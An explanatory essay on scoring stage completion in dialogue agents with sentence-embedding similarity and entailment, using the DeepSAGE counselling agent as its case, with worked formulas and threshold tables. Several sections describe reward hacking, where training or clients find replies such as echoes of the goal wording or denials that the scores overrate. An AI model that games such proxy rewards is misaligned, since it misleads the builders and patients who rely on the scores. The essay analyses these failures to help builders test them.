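# Similarity and entailment scores as rewards for completing stages of a dialogue, and how they are gamed

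## What does it mean to score whether a conversation has reached a goal?

Some dialogue systems lead a person through a conversation in stages, each with its own goal, and the next stage should begin only when the person has met the current goal. After each reply, software must decide whether to stay or move on. One easy way to decide is to write the goal as a sentence and compare the reply with it, using two standard language-processing tools. Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, and textual entailment estimates whether one text implies another. The result is a completion score from 0 to 1, which builders can use to steer a conversation, train the agent that conducts it, or report how well it went. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the person has met the goal, so an agent trained or selected for high scores may get better at raising the score without getting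 better at helping people meet the goal.

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling agent that relies on such a score. The agent conducts the first session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The session has eleven stages, from the greeting to the client's feedback. The clients in the experiments are language models instructed to play people with an anxiety disorder or major depression.

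The third stage is a mood check. In one sample conversation, the counsellor asks the client to rate their current mood from 1 to 10, and the client guesses "maybe a 4". Two other clients might answer the same question differently. One says "I don't know how I feel", an example from Zhang and colleagues. The other, invented here, says "I have given you my mood information". Which of these clients has completed the stage?

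Most people would pick the client who said 4. The stage goal, the written sentence that defines completion, is "Client provides mood information and indicates completion", and Zhang and colleagues count the numeric rating as meeting it. (Read strictly, "maybe a 4" meets only half of the goal, since it doesn't indicate completion.) The client who says "I don't know how I feel" is talking around the goal, which means staying on the subject without meeting it. A therapist might still learn something from this answer. Zhang and colleagues' profile of their anxious client includes trouble naming emotions without prompting, so the answer fits the condition even though it doesn't rate the mood. "I have given you my mood information" is an echo, because it repeats the goal's wording and supplies nothing else. A human listener would notice that the client never gave a rating and ask again.

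A program could check whether a conversation has reached its goal by asking a language model to judge the transcript against written rules. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in simulated scenes, does this. Its instructions tell the judge to grade every goal as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved, to give concrete evidence from the dialogue, and not to infer success from intentions alone. An echo ought to fail under those rules because it provides no such evidence. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also uses a written rubric, but to grade the agent's side of the conversation. An agent that offers compensation before finding out what went wrong has skipped a stage and scores zero. This score doesn't show whether the customer has done anything yet, since an agent can ask a question at the right time and get no answer.

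Similarity and entailment scores are based on the partner's reply, as the benchmark judge's assessment is, but they come from comparing two short texts instead of reading the evidence.

### Similarity

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network computes from a sentence. Training arranges these vectors so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The embedding model in DeepSAGE, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs 384 numbers for each text, according to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2* page. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

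$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. For example, if the vectors have two entries instead of 384, with $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, the products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling $u$ to $(6,8)$ doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. The cosine between $u$ and $(4,-3)$ is 0 because they are at right angles.

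*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted BERT, an earlier general-purpose language model, to produce one vector per sentence, and compared the cosines between these vectors with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Over seven collections of sentence pairs, the rank correlation averaged about 0.75 for the basic model, which is decent agreement, against 0.55 for a plain average of BERT's own output vectors. But the raters judged how related two sentences are, and "I don't know how I feel" is plainly related to a sentence about mood information, so a reply can score high without completing the goal. The cosine is also symmetric, so swapping the goal and the reply doesn't change it, whereas completion depends on whether the client's reply satisfies the goal, not the reverse.

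### Entailment

In natural language inference (NLI), the order of the two texts does matter. The first is the premise, the second is the hypothesis, and the pair gets one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, defined the labels in their instructions to the people who wrote the training data. They asked for one sentence that must be true whenever the premise is true (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one for which neither holds (neutral).

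In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their writers an example photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true, and it contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." "There are animals outdoors" does not entail the caption, because the animals could be cows.

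A model for this task outputs one raw number each for entailment, neutral and contradiction, then uses softmax to convert them into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax raises $e$ to each raw number and divides each result by their sum. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In DeepSAGE, the client's reply is the premise and the stage goal is the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues added this component because similarity alone cannot distinguish a client who meets the goal from one who discusses it without meeting it.

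For "I don't know how I feel" the reasoning seems sound, since not knowing one's mood doesn't imply that one has provided it. The echo is a harder case because entailment concerns what follows *if* the premise is true. If the client had given the mood information, most of the goal would be met. The task doesn't include checking whether the client's claim is true.

Annotators sometimes disagree about the labels. In the corpus of Williams and colleagues, all the annotators agreed on 58% of the pairs they checked, and an individual annotator matched the majority label 89% of the time. One pair combines "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with a sentence about enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. The majority chose neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, which is understandable. An entailment probability of 0.67 is a model's estimate of how such annotators would label a pair, not the probability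 that the client has completed the stage.

### Why builders use these scores

The obvious advantage of similarity and entailment scores is that they take much less computation than asking a large language model to read the transcript after every turn. Reimers and Gurevych needed about 65 hours to run BERT on all 50 million pairings of 10,000 sentences, and cut the search for the closest pair to about 5 seconds by computing one embedding per sentence. That saving matters more for search engines than for stage checks, which compare one reply with one goal per turn. Even the slower method averaged over 200 pairs a second on a 2019-era graphics processor, and Qualcomm describes the embedding model as small enough for a phone.

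Each turn also gets a graded score. Replies scoring 0.6 and 0.2 both fall short, but the difference can suggest whether the last question helped. DeepSAGE's sessions with anxious clients run to about 46 counsellor utterances, and it would be hard to tell from a single pass or fail at the end which of them helped.

This approach also reduces the labelling work, because a builder can add a stage by writing one sentence instead of collecting counselling transcripts and marking where each client met each goal. It relies on existing labels that people made for other texts. The corpus of Bowman and colleagues has about 570,000 sentence pairs from photo captions, and that of Williams and colleagues has 433,000 from ten kinds of writing and speech, including face-to-face and telephone conversation.

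Entailment models trained on other kinds of text can do poorly on dialogue. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) took a model trained on caption pairs and tested it on sentence pairs from chat conversations. It got 47% right. The same architecture got 90% after training on dialogue pairs, and always guessing the most common label would have got 35%. The paper attributes the gap to the difference between captions and conversation. Part of it may come from the paper's looser labelling, which treats "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" as a contradiction, though one person could be both. Newer models with broader training data probably transfer better. Still, training without labelled dialogues lowers accuracy, and a builder who has none can't easily measure by how much.

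### A gate, a reward or a metric

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a number called a reward that the training program computes after each step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability depending on the situation. In DeepSAGE, the actions are seven counselling intentions, such as Support, Clarify and Identify Feelings. The policy picks one, and a language model puts it into words. Training runs many conversations and makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely.

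Suppose a client says "I don't know how I feel" and an untrained policy gives each intention a probability of one in seven. If Identify Feelings tends to be followed by more reward than the alternatives, its probability might rise to one in five after one update, and further after the next. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on 200 conversations using Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that discourages large changes in any one update. The client's actual mood affects training only to the extent that the reward reflects it.

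The same completion score can serve as a gate, a reward or a metric, and a mistake costs something different in each case.

A score used as a gate decides when a conversation moves to its next stage, so a scoring error affects only that conversation. DeepSAGE moves on when the score reaches 0.8. Replies scored 0.81 and 0.99 therefore have the same effect, and an error matters only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold. If the score is too high, the counsellor can leave the mood check without learning the client's mood, and the session never returns to that stage because the controller only moves forward. If the score is too low, the counsellor keeps asking a question the client has already answered, until a turn limit forces a transition to the next stage.

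When the score is used as a reward, small differences matter anywhere on the scale. If echoes score 0.7 and honest but clumsy answers score 0.5, training favours questions that bring out echoes, even if neither reply would pass the gate. The agent then carries the habit into every later conversation. A large error can be harmless if it is the same for every reply. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the order of the replies unchanged, though it would slightly reward the agent for prolonging the conversation.

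A metric measures how well the system did. Averaging over a hundred sessions reduces random errors but not a consistent bias, and adding more sessions only makes the biased figure look more precise. That misleads anyone who relies on the figure, for instance to choose between two agents or to decide that one is ready for patients.

DeepSAGE uses its completion score as the gate and averages that score over the stages to measure session success. The reward is a separate formula that includes entailment probabilities but takes them from the counsellor's words.

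### Proxies and gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. The completion score is a proxy for meeting a stage goal. The stage goal is arguably a proxy too, since a therapist wants to understand how the client is doing, and "provides mood information" roughly describes that.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same point about schools. Achievement tests can show what pupils know when teachers teach in the ordinary way, but they lose that value when test scores become the purpose of the teaching. The law has several variants, all of which involve pressure on the measure.

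Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for high scores, separates gaming from scoring error. If one client happens to say "I have given you my mood information" and the score passes it, that is an ordinary classification error. Gaming, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking, means raising a proxy without a matching gain in what it stands for, and it requires a search for high scores. The search can be training, a developer who tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the top scorer, or a client who wants the session over and has worked out which phrases end a stage. Training has no intention to cheat, but it can still find every sort of reply that the score overrates, provided such replies turn up often enough to affect the reward.

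Comparing conversations from before and after training would help distinguish errors from gaming. Suppose people read 100 mood checks from before training and find 2 echoes that passed, then read 100 from after training and find 30, with no more real mood ratings than before. The first 2 are errors, and the rise to 30 is gaming if training on the score caused it. Zhang and colleagues report no gaming of their completion score, and they publish no such count.

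## How are similarity and entailment combined into a completion score?

DeepSAGE's completion score is an average of two numbers. One is the rescaled cosine similarity between the client's latest reply and the stage goal, and the other is the estimated probability that the reply entails the goal. The session moves to its next stage when the average reaches 0.8 or the stage runs out of turns. It's hard to tell from the 0.8 threshold alone how strict this requirement is.

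Zhang and colleagues took the eleven stages from the clinical literature on first sessions and gave each one a goal and a turn limit. For the agenda stage, the table shows their definition of a finished agenda. The other goals are the sentences DeepSAGE compares with the client's replies.

| Stage | Stage goal | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greet | Client provides a valid greeting | 2 |
| 2. Set agenda | The topics the client agrees to, plus any the client adds | 3 |
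| 3. Mood check | Client provides mood information and indicates completion | 3 |
| 4. Obtain update | Client provides updates and indicates completion | 10 |
| 5. Discuss diagnosis | Client demonstrates consistent understanding | 10 |
| 6. Identify problems and purposes | Client confirms agreement with the identified purposes | 10 |
| 7. Educate about cognitive model | Client demonstrates a clear understanding | 10 |
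| 8. Apply cognitive model | Client applies the model correctly and consistently | 10 |
| 9. Elicit summary | Client agrees with all summary points | 3 |
| 10. Review homework | Client agrees to all homework | 3 |
| 11. Elicit feedback | Client provides feedback and indicates completion | 3 |

Four stages require the client to supply something (a greeting, a mood, an update or feedback), another four require the client's agreement, and three require the client's understanding. The goal sentences leave out all specific details. For example, "Client agrees to all homework" stays the same whether the homework is texting a friend or keeping a diary. A builder can therefore reuse the sentence for every client, but comparing a reply with it can't show which homework the client agreed to.

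After each exchange, DeepSAGE scores only the client's latest reply, without the counsellor's question or anything the client said earlier. Suppose a client rates their mood in one reply and says in the next that they have nothing to add. Together the two replies meet the mood-check goal, but DeepSAGE compares each one with the whole goal and doesn't add their scores.

### Rescaling the cosine

Qualcomm says the embedding model was trained on more than a billion sentence pairs. The model converts the goal and the reply into vectors separately, so a builder can compute each goal's vector once and reuse it.

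Most of the cosines that Zhang and colleagues observed fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so they stretched that range to cover the whole scale. A cosine $c$ of 0.3 or less becomes a similarity score $s$ of 0, a cosine of 0.7 or more becomes 1, and the values between follow a straight line:

$$s = \frac{c - 0.3}{0.4} \quad \text{for } 0.3 < c < 0.7$$

A cosine of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.6 becomes 0.75. The stretch multiplies differences within the range by 2.5, so a rewording that raises the cosine by 0.04 raises the similarity score by 0.1. Differences outside the range disappear. For example, cosines of 0.7 and 0.95 both become 1, so a near copy of the goal scores no higher on similarity than a looser paraphrase.

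The same cut-offs apply to all eleven goals, which is convenient but a strong assumption. Most greetings come from a small stock of phrases, but a client who applies the cognitive model (the idea that thoughts lead to feelings, which lead to behaviour) might talk about a late essay or an argument with a sister. The typical cosine of a good reply probably differs between those two stages, so a cosine of 0.5 could be a strong match in one and a weak match in the other. To check, a builder would need to compare each stage's cosines with human judgements of which replies met the goal.

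### Adding entailment

The entailment model, nli-distilroberta-base, is a cross-encoder, so it processes the two texts together instead of turning each into a vector first. This lets it relate particular words in the reply to particular words in the goal, but it has to run again for every reply. Its description page, SentenceTransformers' *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, lists the corpora of Bowman and colleagues and of Williams and colleagues as the training data, and neither consists of counselling sessions.

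DeepSAGE keeps only one of the model's three probabilities, the one for entailment, so contradiction and neutral count equally against the client. In the homework stage, a client who refuses the homework and a client who changes the subject could both get an entailment probability of 0.05, though a therapist would respond to them differently.

Zhang and colleagues added entailment to catch clients who discuss a goal without meeting it. If DeepSAGE used only the rescaled similarity and kept the threshold of 0.8, any reply with a cosine of at least 0.62 would end the stage. With the average, a reply with an entailment probability of zero can't score above 0.5, which is too low to end the stage, however similar the reply is to the goal. This works as long as the entailment model gives low probabilities to replies that discuss the goal without meeting it.

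That argument shows why similarity isn't enough, but not why the score needs it at all. With a perfect entailment model, the cosine would only block good replies that use different words from the goal. It is still reasonable to keep the cosine because entailment models make mistakes, and a reply that has nothing to do with mood is less likely to be accepted by mistake if it also has to resemble a sentence about mood. The cosine can also give some indication of whether a client is getting closer to the subject while the entailment probability is still near zero, which helps if a builder wants a graded score rather than only a pass/fail test.

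Neither argument shows how much weight the cosine should have. Zhang and colleagues weight the two parts equally. Their ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, replaces the learned policy with random choices but leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't test the weighting. To learn whether the cosine improves the gate's decisions, researchers could run the gate with each half of the score removed in turn and have people judge the replies that passed.

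### What a threshold of 0.8 requires

In their main text, Zhang and colleagues add the two parts and then normalise the sum to the range from 0 to 1, without giving the method. Their appendix gives the completion score $G$ as an average, where $e$ is the entailment probability:

$$G = \frac{s + e}{2}$$

Someone implementing the score from the main text alone might cap the sum at 1, which would also keep it in the right range. A cosine of 0.62 would then be enough to pass without any entailment, and "I don't know how I feel" could complete the mood check.

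When the two parts are averaged, they must add up to 1.6 for a score of 0.8. Neither part can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.6. A similarity score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw cosine of 0.54, so a reply fails if its cosine is below 0.54 or its entailment probability is below 0.6, however high the other value is.

Above those minimums, strength in one part can make up for weakness in the other. Substituting the rescaling formula into $s + e \geq 1.6$ gives the lowest cosine that passes:

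$$c \geq 0.94 - 0.4e \quad \text{for } 0.6 \leq e \leq 1$$

At an entailment probability of 0.8, for example, the cosine has to be at least 0.62. Raising the cosine by only 0.04 makes up for a 0.1 drop in entailment probability, but increases in the cosine above 0.7 don't count.

For example, take two replies to a mood check, with invented cosines and probabilities. One client says "My mood is about a 4 today, and that's everything." The reply's cosine with the goal is 0.62, which becomes a similarity score of 0.80. Averaging that with the entailment probability of 0.90 gives 0.85, so the session moves on. The other client says "I don't know how I feel." This reply has a cosine of 0.66 and so a higher similarity score, 0.90, but its entailment probability is only 0.04. The average is 0.47, so the counsellor tries again.

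The same arithmetic can give a good answer too low a score. Suppose a client says "Four, and that's it", with a cosine of 0.50 and an entailment probability of 1. The completion score is 0.75, so the counsellor would ask about mood again even though the entailment probability is at its maximum.

Rescaling makes this less likely because it raises every cosine between 0.5 and 1, and replies with a cosine below 0.54 fail with or without rescaling. If DeepSAGE averaged the raw cosine with the entailment probability, a reply with perfect entailment would need a cosine of 0.6 instead of 0.54 to pass, and a reply with a cosine of 0.7 would need an entailment probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6.

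How much each part affects the result also depends on how the entailment probabilities are spread. Classifiers often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If this one does, replies near 0 all fail, and replies near 1 pass when their cosine is above roughly 0.54. Which of the apparently successful replies count would then depend on the cosine, even though Zhang and colleagues added entailment because they didn't trust the cosine alone for this.

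### When the turns run out

A stage can end on a reply that scores below the 0.8 threshold. DeepSAGE first checks whether the score has reached the threshold, then whether the stage has reached its turn limit. If neither has happened, the policy chooses the counsellor's next intention. If the turn limit ends the stage, DeepSAGE forces a transition to the next one, even though the client has not met the current stage's goal. A client could therefore miss all eleven goals and still reach the end of the session.

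Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about what counts as a turn. Their appendix counts counsellor and client messages separately, so each exchange uses two turns, and the eleven limits together would allow at most 36 exchanges. But DeepSAGE's sessions averaged 46 to 48 counsellor utterances, and those of a baseline with the same gate averaged 64.5 to 66. If a turn is a full exchange, the limits add up to 67 exchanges, which fits both systems. The baseline, which had no policy for choosing intentions, would then have used nearly all its available turns.

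### Testing the threshold

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSAGE at four completion thresholds. The minimums in the table follow from the formula, and the last three columns are their results. The forced-transition figure is the share of all transitions triggered by the turn limit.

| Threshold | Minimum for each part | Minimum raw cosine | Forced transitions | Turns per session | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
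| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 52.62 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 86.03 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 102.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 122.67 | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.6, almost every stage ended with a reply that reached it. At 0.8, the turn limit ended about four of the eleven stages in an average session, and at 0.9 it ended about seven.

Zhang and colleagues label the turns as counsellor utterances, but 102 turns at a threshold of 0.8 would exceed the limits, which add up to 67. They probably counted messages from both sides, which would mean about 51 exchanges, still slightly more than the 46 to 48 in their main experiment. The average score differs more, at 0.68 here and about 0.85 in the main experiment with the same threshold. They don't explain the difference, so it's safer to compare the rows of this table with each other than with results elsewhere in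 the paper.

The average score is highest at the most lenient threshold, probably because a stage's score comes from its last reply rather than its best one. The session-level average is defined this way in the main experiment, and that definition fits the numbers here. Suppose a client's second reply scores 0.74. At a threshold of 0.6, the stage ends there and records 0.74. At 0.8, the counsellor keeps going, the client gets vaguer or more tired of the question, and the stage might end at its limit on a reply that scores 0.4. If 61% of the stages at the 0.8 setting ended on scores of at least 0.8 and the overall average was 0.68, the stages that reached their limit must have averaged below 0.5.

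Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8, although 0.6 does better on every result in the table, with a higher average score, shorter sessions and no forced transitions. They say they also considered user engagement, which the table doesn't include. They may have thought, sensibly, that 0.6 lets too many clients through. At 0.6, a reply with an entailment probability of only 0.2 passes if its cosine is at least 0.7, which hardly seems like verification. But the table doesn't show how many of the passing replies met their goals.

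The test therefore measures how strict the gate is, not whether its decisions are right. Forced transitions would become more common at higher thresholds with almost any score, even one based only on the length of the client's reply, because fewer replies would reach the threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe the transitions at their chosen settings as "primarily driven by genuine goal satisfaction". The figures support the weaker claim that most transitions came from a reply reaching the threshold, which indicates genuine satisfaction only if the score is accurate.

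Human judgements could settle the choice between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose people read 100 replies that scored between the two thresholds. If they judged that 90 had met the goal, a threshold of 0.8 would mostly be making clients repeat themselves, whereas if they judged that only 10 had, a threshold of 0.6 would mostly be letting clients leave stages unfinished. The forced-transition rates could be the same in both cases.

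The rates also depend on the counsellor's behaviour. With the threshold fixed at 0.8, Zhang and colleagues varied one weight in the training reward, and the share of forced transitions ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 without a steady trend. Some of that variation may be chance, so small differences between thresholds are weak evidence that the threshold matters. The rise from 0.00 to 0.67 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

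### Measuring progress without a goal sentence

Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, also used sentence embeddings to follow a conversation, but they compared it with past conversations rather than with a written goal. In their dialogues, one person tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. They embedded every utterance and averaged the vectors within each dialogue, giving the last utterance about 1.35 times the weight of the first. Then they sorted 577 dialogues into 21 clusters by similarity.

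Each cluster's value is the average success of its dialogues. Success here combines the donation with other attributes that tended to go with donating, such as positive sentiment. The estimate for a new dialogue is a weighted average of the cluster values, in which nearer clusters count for more. The weights come from applying softmax to one divided by each distance. For example, with two clusters at distances of 0.5 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the nearer cluster has a value of 1 and the other −1, the estimate is 0.46. As the conversation continues, its average vector moves and the estimate changes.

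To test the estimates, three annotators rated whether each sentence in 12 dialogues moved towards or away from a donation. The cluster-based estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with the annotators' running totals, compared with 0.48 for a language model that Sanders and colleagues trained to predict success directly from the text. The clusters were better at predicting the outcome of a whole dialogue. The trend in their estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with the final success score, compared with 0.57 for the trained model. A dialogue's position among earlier ones seems to give some information about how it will end, but very little about which utterances moved it forward, which is the information a stage gate needs.

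Twelve dialogues is a small sample, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Sanders and colleagues also studied persuasion, which is a different task, and used neither goal sentences nor entailment, so their result doesn't measure how accurate DeepSAGE's score is. But it shows that an embedding-based measure can track outcomes fairly well and still be nearly useless for single turns, so a builder should check single turns separately.

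The cluster method also takes more preparation than writing a goal sentence. Sanders and colleagues needed hundreds of finished dialogues with known donations before they could score a new one, and a different task would need its own set of dialogues.

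## Which replies do the two scores get wrong?

Similarity and entailment don't fail on the same replies, so it helps to sort replies into kinds and check each kind against both scores. The homework stage makes a convenient example because its goal is short: "Client agrees to all homework". Suppose the counsellor has suggested a walk with a friend one day this week and asks whether the client will do it. The client might give any of these invented answers:

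- Talking around the goal: "Homework has always been hard for me."
- Echo: "I agree to all homework."
- Denial in the goal's words: "I don't agree to all homework."
- Hedged agreement: "I guess I could try, but I don't know if I'll go."
- Indirect acceptance: "I could do Tuesday."
- Completion in the client's own words: "Okay, I'll text Sam tonight and we'll go round the park."

Most listeners would take the offer of Tuesday and the plan to text Sam as agreement, but not the denial or the remark that homework is hard. The hedged answer is ambiguous.

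An echo is harder to identify in the homework stage than in the mood check, where a listener can notice that the rating is missing. "I agree to all homework" could be a sincere promise, if a stiff one. It's an echo only if the client doesn't mean it, perhaps because they just want to finish the stage, and no score based on the words alone could separate the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues print eleven client replies from DeepSAGE's sessions but don't give their scores. Evidence about misjudged replies must therefore come from tests of comparable models on other kinds of text or, where there are no tests, from reasoning about how the two scores work.

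### Talking around the goal

People who label sentence pairs for similarity give credit for a shared topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives their scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. Texts on different topics get 0, texts on the same topic that aren't equivalent get 0.2, and texts that also share some details get 0.4. An embedding model that reproduced these labels perfectly would still place "Homework has always been hard for me" closer to the homework goal than a remark about the weather.

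Embedding models often give higher similarity scores than people do. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the models Cao tested gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8. The top of that range is well above the 0.54 a reply needs to pass DeepSAGE's gate, although cosines from different models aren't strictly comparable.

An answer can also be on topic but wrong. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) used embeddings to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. When the detector was set to catch 95% of the hallucinated answers, it also flagged all the correct ones. With the target lowered to 67%, it still flagged about 78% of the correct answers. GPT-4, used as the judge instead, flagged only 7% of them. Checking facts is probably harder for embeddings than checking whether a client agreed to something, since a false answer can differ from a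 true one by a single name or date. But both tasks require telling apart texts that are nearly alike but differ in the part that matters.

Entailment should do much better than similarity on short replies that plainly miss the goal. For example, someone can say that homework has always been hard for them without agreeing to do it. Zhang and colleagues' reason for adding entailment is therefore sound for such replies.

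Long replies are harder to judge because a client can avoid a goal at first and then meet it in the same reply. In one printed exchange, the counsellor asks about recent situations that may have affected the client's mood. The client begins "I don't know if there's been anything major" and then describes the pressure of keeping up with classes while working. Zhang and colleagues count this as an update, which seems right. But it opens with the same three words as "I don't know how I feel", their example of a reply that misses its goal. The rest of the reply is what distinguishes it, and the embedding model has to compress nearly 80 words, including an aside about how everyone is dealing with a lot, into one vector.

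### Echoes

An echo shares most of its words with the goal, and shared words pull embeddings together even when the meanings differ. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured this with sets of three sentences. Each set has an anchor, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and a distractor that keeps many of its words but changes the meaning. A model succeeds on a set if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

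The two dedicated embedding models in the test were almost perfect when the distractor replaced an entity, such as a name. They did much worse when the distractor kept the entities and changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Both models are recent and far larger than DeepSAGE's, so a bigger embedding model probably wouldn't solve the problem.

In a stage check, the goal is the anchor, an honest reply in the client's own words is the paraphrase, and an echo of the goal is the distractor. Rizwan and colleagues also found that common metrics for comparing a summary with a reference text give higher scores to summaries that reuse the reference's wording. A stage goal acts as a reference text of about six words, so a client who happens to use two or three of them gets a real advantage.

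Entailment probably overrates echoes as well. Agreeing, greeting and promising are speech acts, things people do by saying something. A client who says "Sure" performs the speech act that "Client agrees to all homework" describes in the third person. In the photo-caption corpus that helped train DeepSAGE's entailment model, both sentences in a pair describe the same scene from outside, so the corpus gave the model little training in inferring from "Sure" that somebody agrees.

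"I agree to all homework" is different because it both performs the act of agreeing and describes it. To infer the goal from it, the model only has to identify "I" as the client. It would be surprising if the goal were easier to infer from "Sure", though nobody seems to have measured this with stage goals.

We can't learn much about echoes from DeepSAGE's own sessions, because the simulated client is instructed not to state the stage goal explicitly, and its prompt contains the stage's name but not its goal sentence. A real client has no such rule and might well repeat a phrase the counsellor has just used.

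### Denials in the goal's words

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding. Cao gives the example of a headline reporting that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. People rated its similarity to a reworded version at 0.96. Of nine embedding models, eight placed the headline closer to its negation than to the reworded version, and the ninth scored the two equally. In one model, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.94 with the negation and 0.82 with the reworded version.

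To test this on more than one headline, Cao took a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, used a software tool to negate one sentence in each pair, and compared the cosine similarities. The table shows how often a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its original partner, averaged over the models.

| Human similarity of the original pair | Closer to its own negation |
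|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (very different) | 99.27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly the same) | 22.75% |

The models therefore embed a negated sentence much like a rough paraphrase. The cosines between sentences and their negations were all at least 0.6, which DeepSAGE's rescaling would turn into a similarity score of at least 0.75. Cao didn't test DeepSAGE's embedding model, and a client's denial wouldn't match the goal as closely as a machine-made negation matches its original sentence.

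*Privacy Washing* (2026) uses DeepSAGE's embedding model to look for statements in privacy policies that contradict each other. A panel of judges reviewed only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, so the number of contradictions below that is unknown. Of the contradictions the panel confirmed, 40.6% had cosines between 0.50 and 0.55, and the other 59.4% had higher ones. The model can therefore give two contradictory statements a cosine high enough to pass DeepSAGE's gate.

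It would be natural to conclude that embeddings ignore the word "not", but they don't. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how far "not" moves a text's vector in models that embed images and text together. The shift was 31% of the vector's length and pointed in a fairly consistent direction from one concept to the next. That sounds like a lot. But if two vectors have length 1 and their ends are 0.31 apart, the cosine between them is

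$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

The cosine falls with the square of the distance between the vectors, so a moderate shift barely affects it. The vector contains information about negation, but the cosine gives it very little weight.

Some changes in meaning may be harder to detect than negation. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models in many languages with minimal pairs, sentences that differ by one small edit. The models handled explicit negation better than antonyms, swapped roles or more general terms, but no model was right every time. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that antonyms moved sentence embeddings more than synonyms did, but less than one would expect for opposite meanings, and suggests that the many shared words may be the reason. So "I refuse all homework" might score at least as high on similarity as "I don't agree to all homework". A client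 could also swap the roles, saying "I'm glad you agree with my summary" in a stage that requires the client to agree with the counsellor's summary.

Better results on tests like these wouldn't necessarily help DeepSAGE. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) proposed that a paraphrase should be clearly closer to the original sentence than a version with one word replaced by its antonym. Suppose an embedding model gives the paraphrase a cosine of 0.90 and the antonym version 0.75. The model passes the test easily, but DeepSAGE's rescaling turns both cosines into 1, so the gate receives the same score for both sentences.

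Plain denials should still fail on entailment, since "I don't agree to all homework" directly contradicts the goal. Partial denials are more likely to pass wrongly. "I agree to all the homework except the diary" contains nearly every word of the goal, but the word "except" makes the goal false. Judging this reply correctly requires reading it to the end, whereas four words can be enough to settle a mood check.

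### Hedged agreement

Seven of the eleven client replies printed in DeepSAGE contain "I guess". Zhang and colleagues wanted this hedging and told the simulated clients to be hesitant, vague or only partly responsive. DeepSAGE therefore has to judge hedged agreement more often than any other kind of reply, and it is probably also the kind people would disagree about most.

The homework example shows the problem. The counsellor asks what small action the client could take this week. The client answers, "I guess I could maybe try breaking one assignment into smaller parts", but adds that it may not make a difference. The counsellor then asks how the client feels about setting a small goal and what might make it easier to follow through. The client says it sounds good, "but I'm worried I won't actually do it", then suggests working for 15 minutes a day and doubts that too.

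This client has agreed to all homework in a loose sense, since they proposed the task and a schedule for it. But they are unsure whether the task will help and whether they will do it at all. A therapist would probably ask how likely the client is to start before moving on. The goal sentence doesn't cover that likelihood because "agrees" can mean either a firm promise or a reluctant maybe.

Zhang and colleagues' commentary describes a different conversation. In it, the client agrees to text a friend and then reflects on vulnerability and on expecting less from the friend's reaction. The printed dialogue contains no friend and no text message. Other examples have similar mismatches:

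| Stage | The commentary describes | The printed client talks about |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain update | A missed deadline | Pressure from classes and work |
| Identify problems and purposes | Comparing themselves with others in class | Avoiding studying for exams |
| Apply cognitive model | A presentation | A paper written the night before it was due |
| Review homework | Agreeing to text a friend | Maybe splitting up an assignment |

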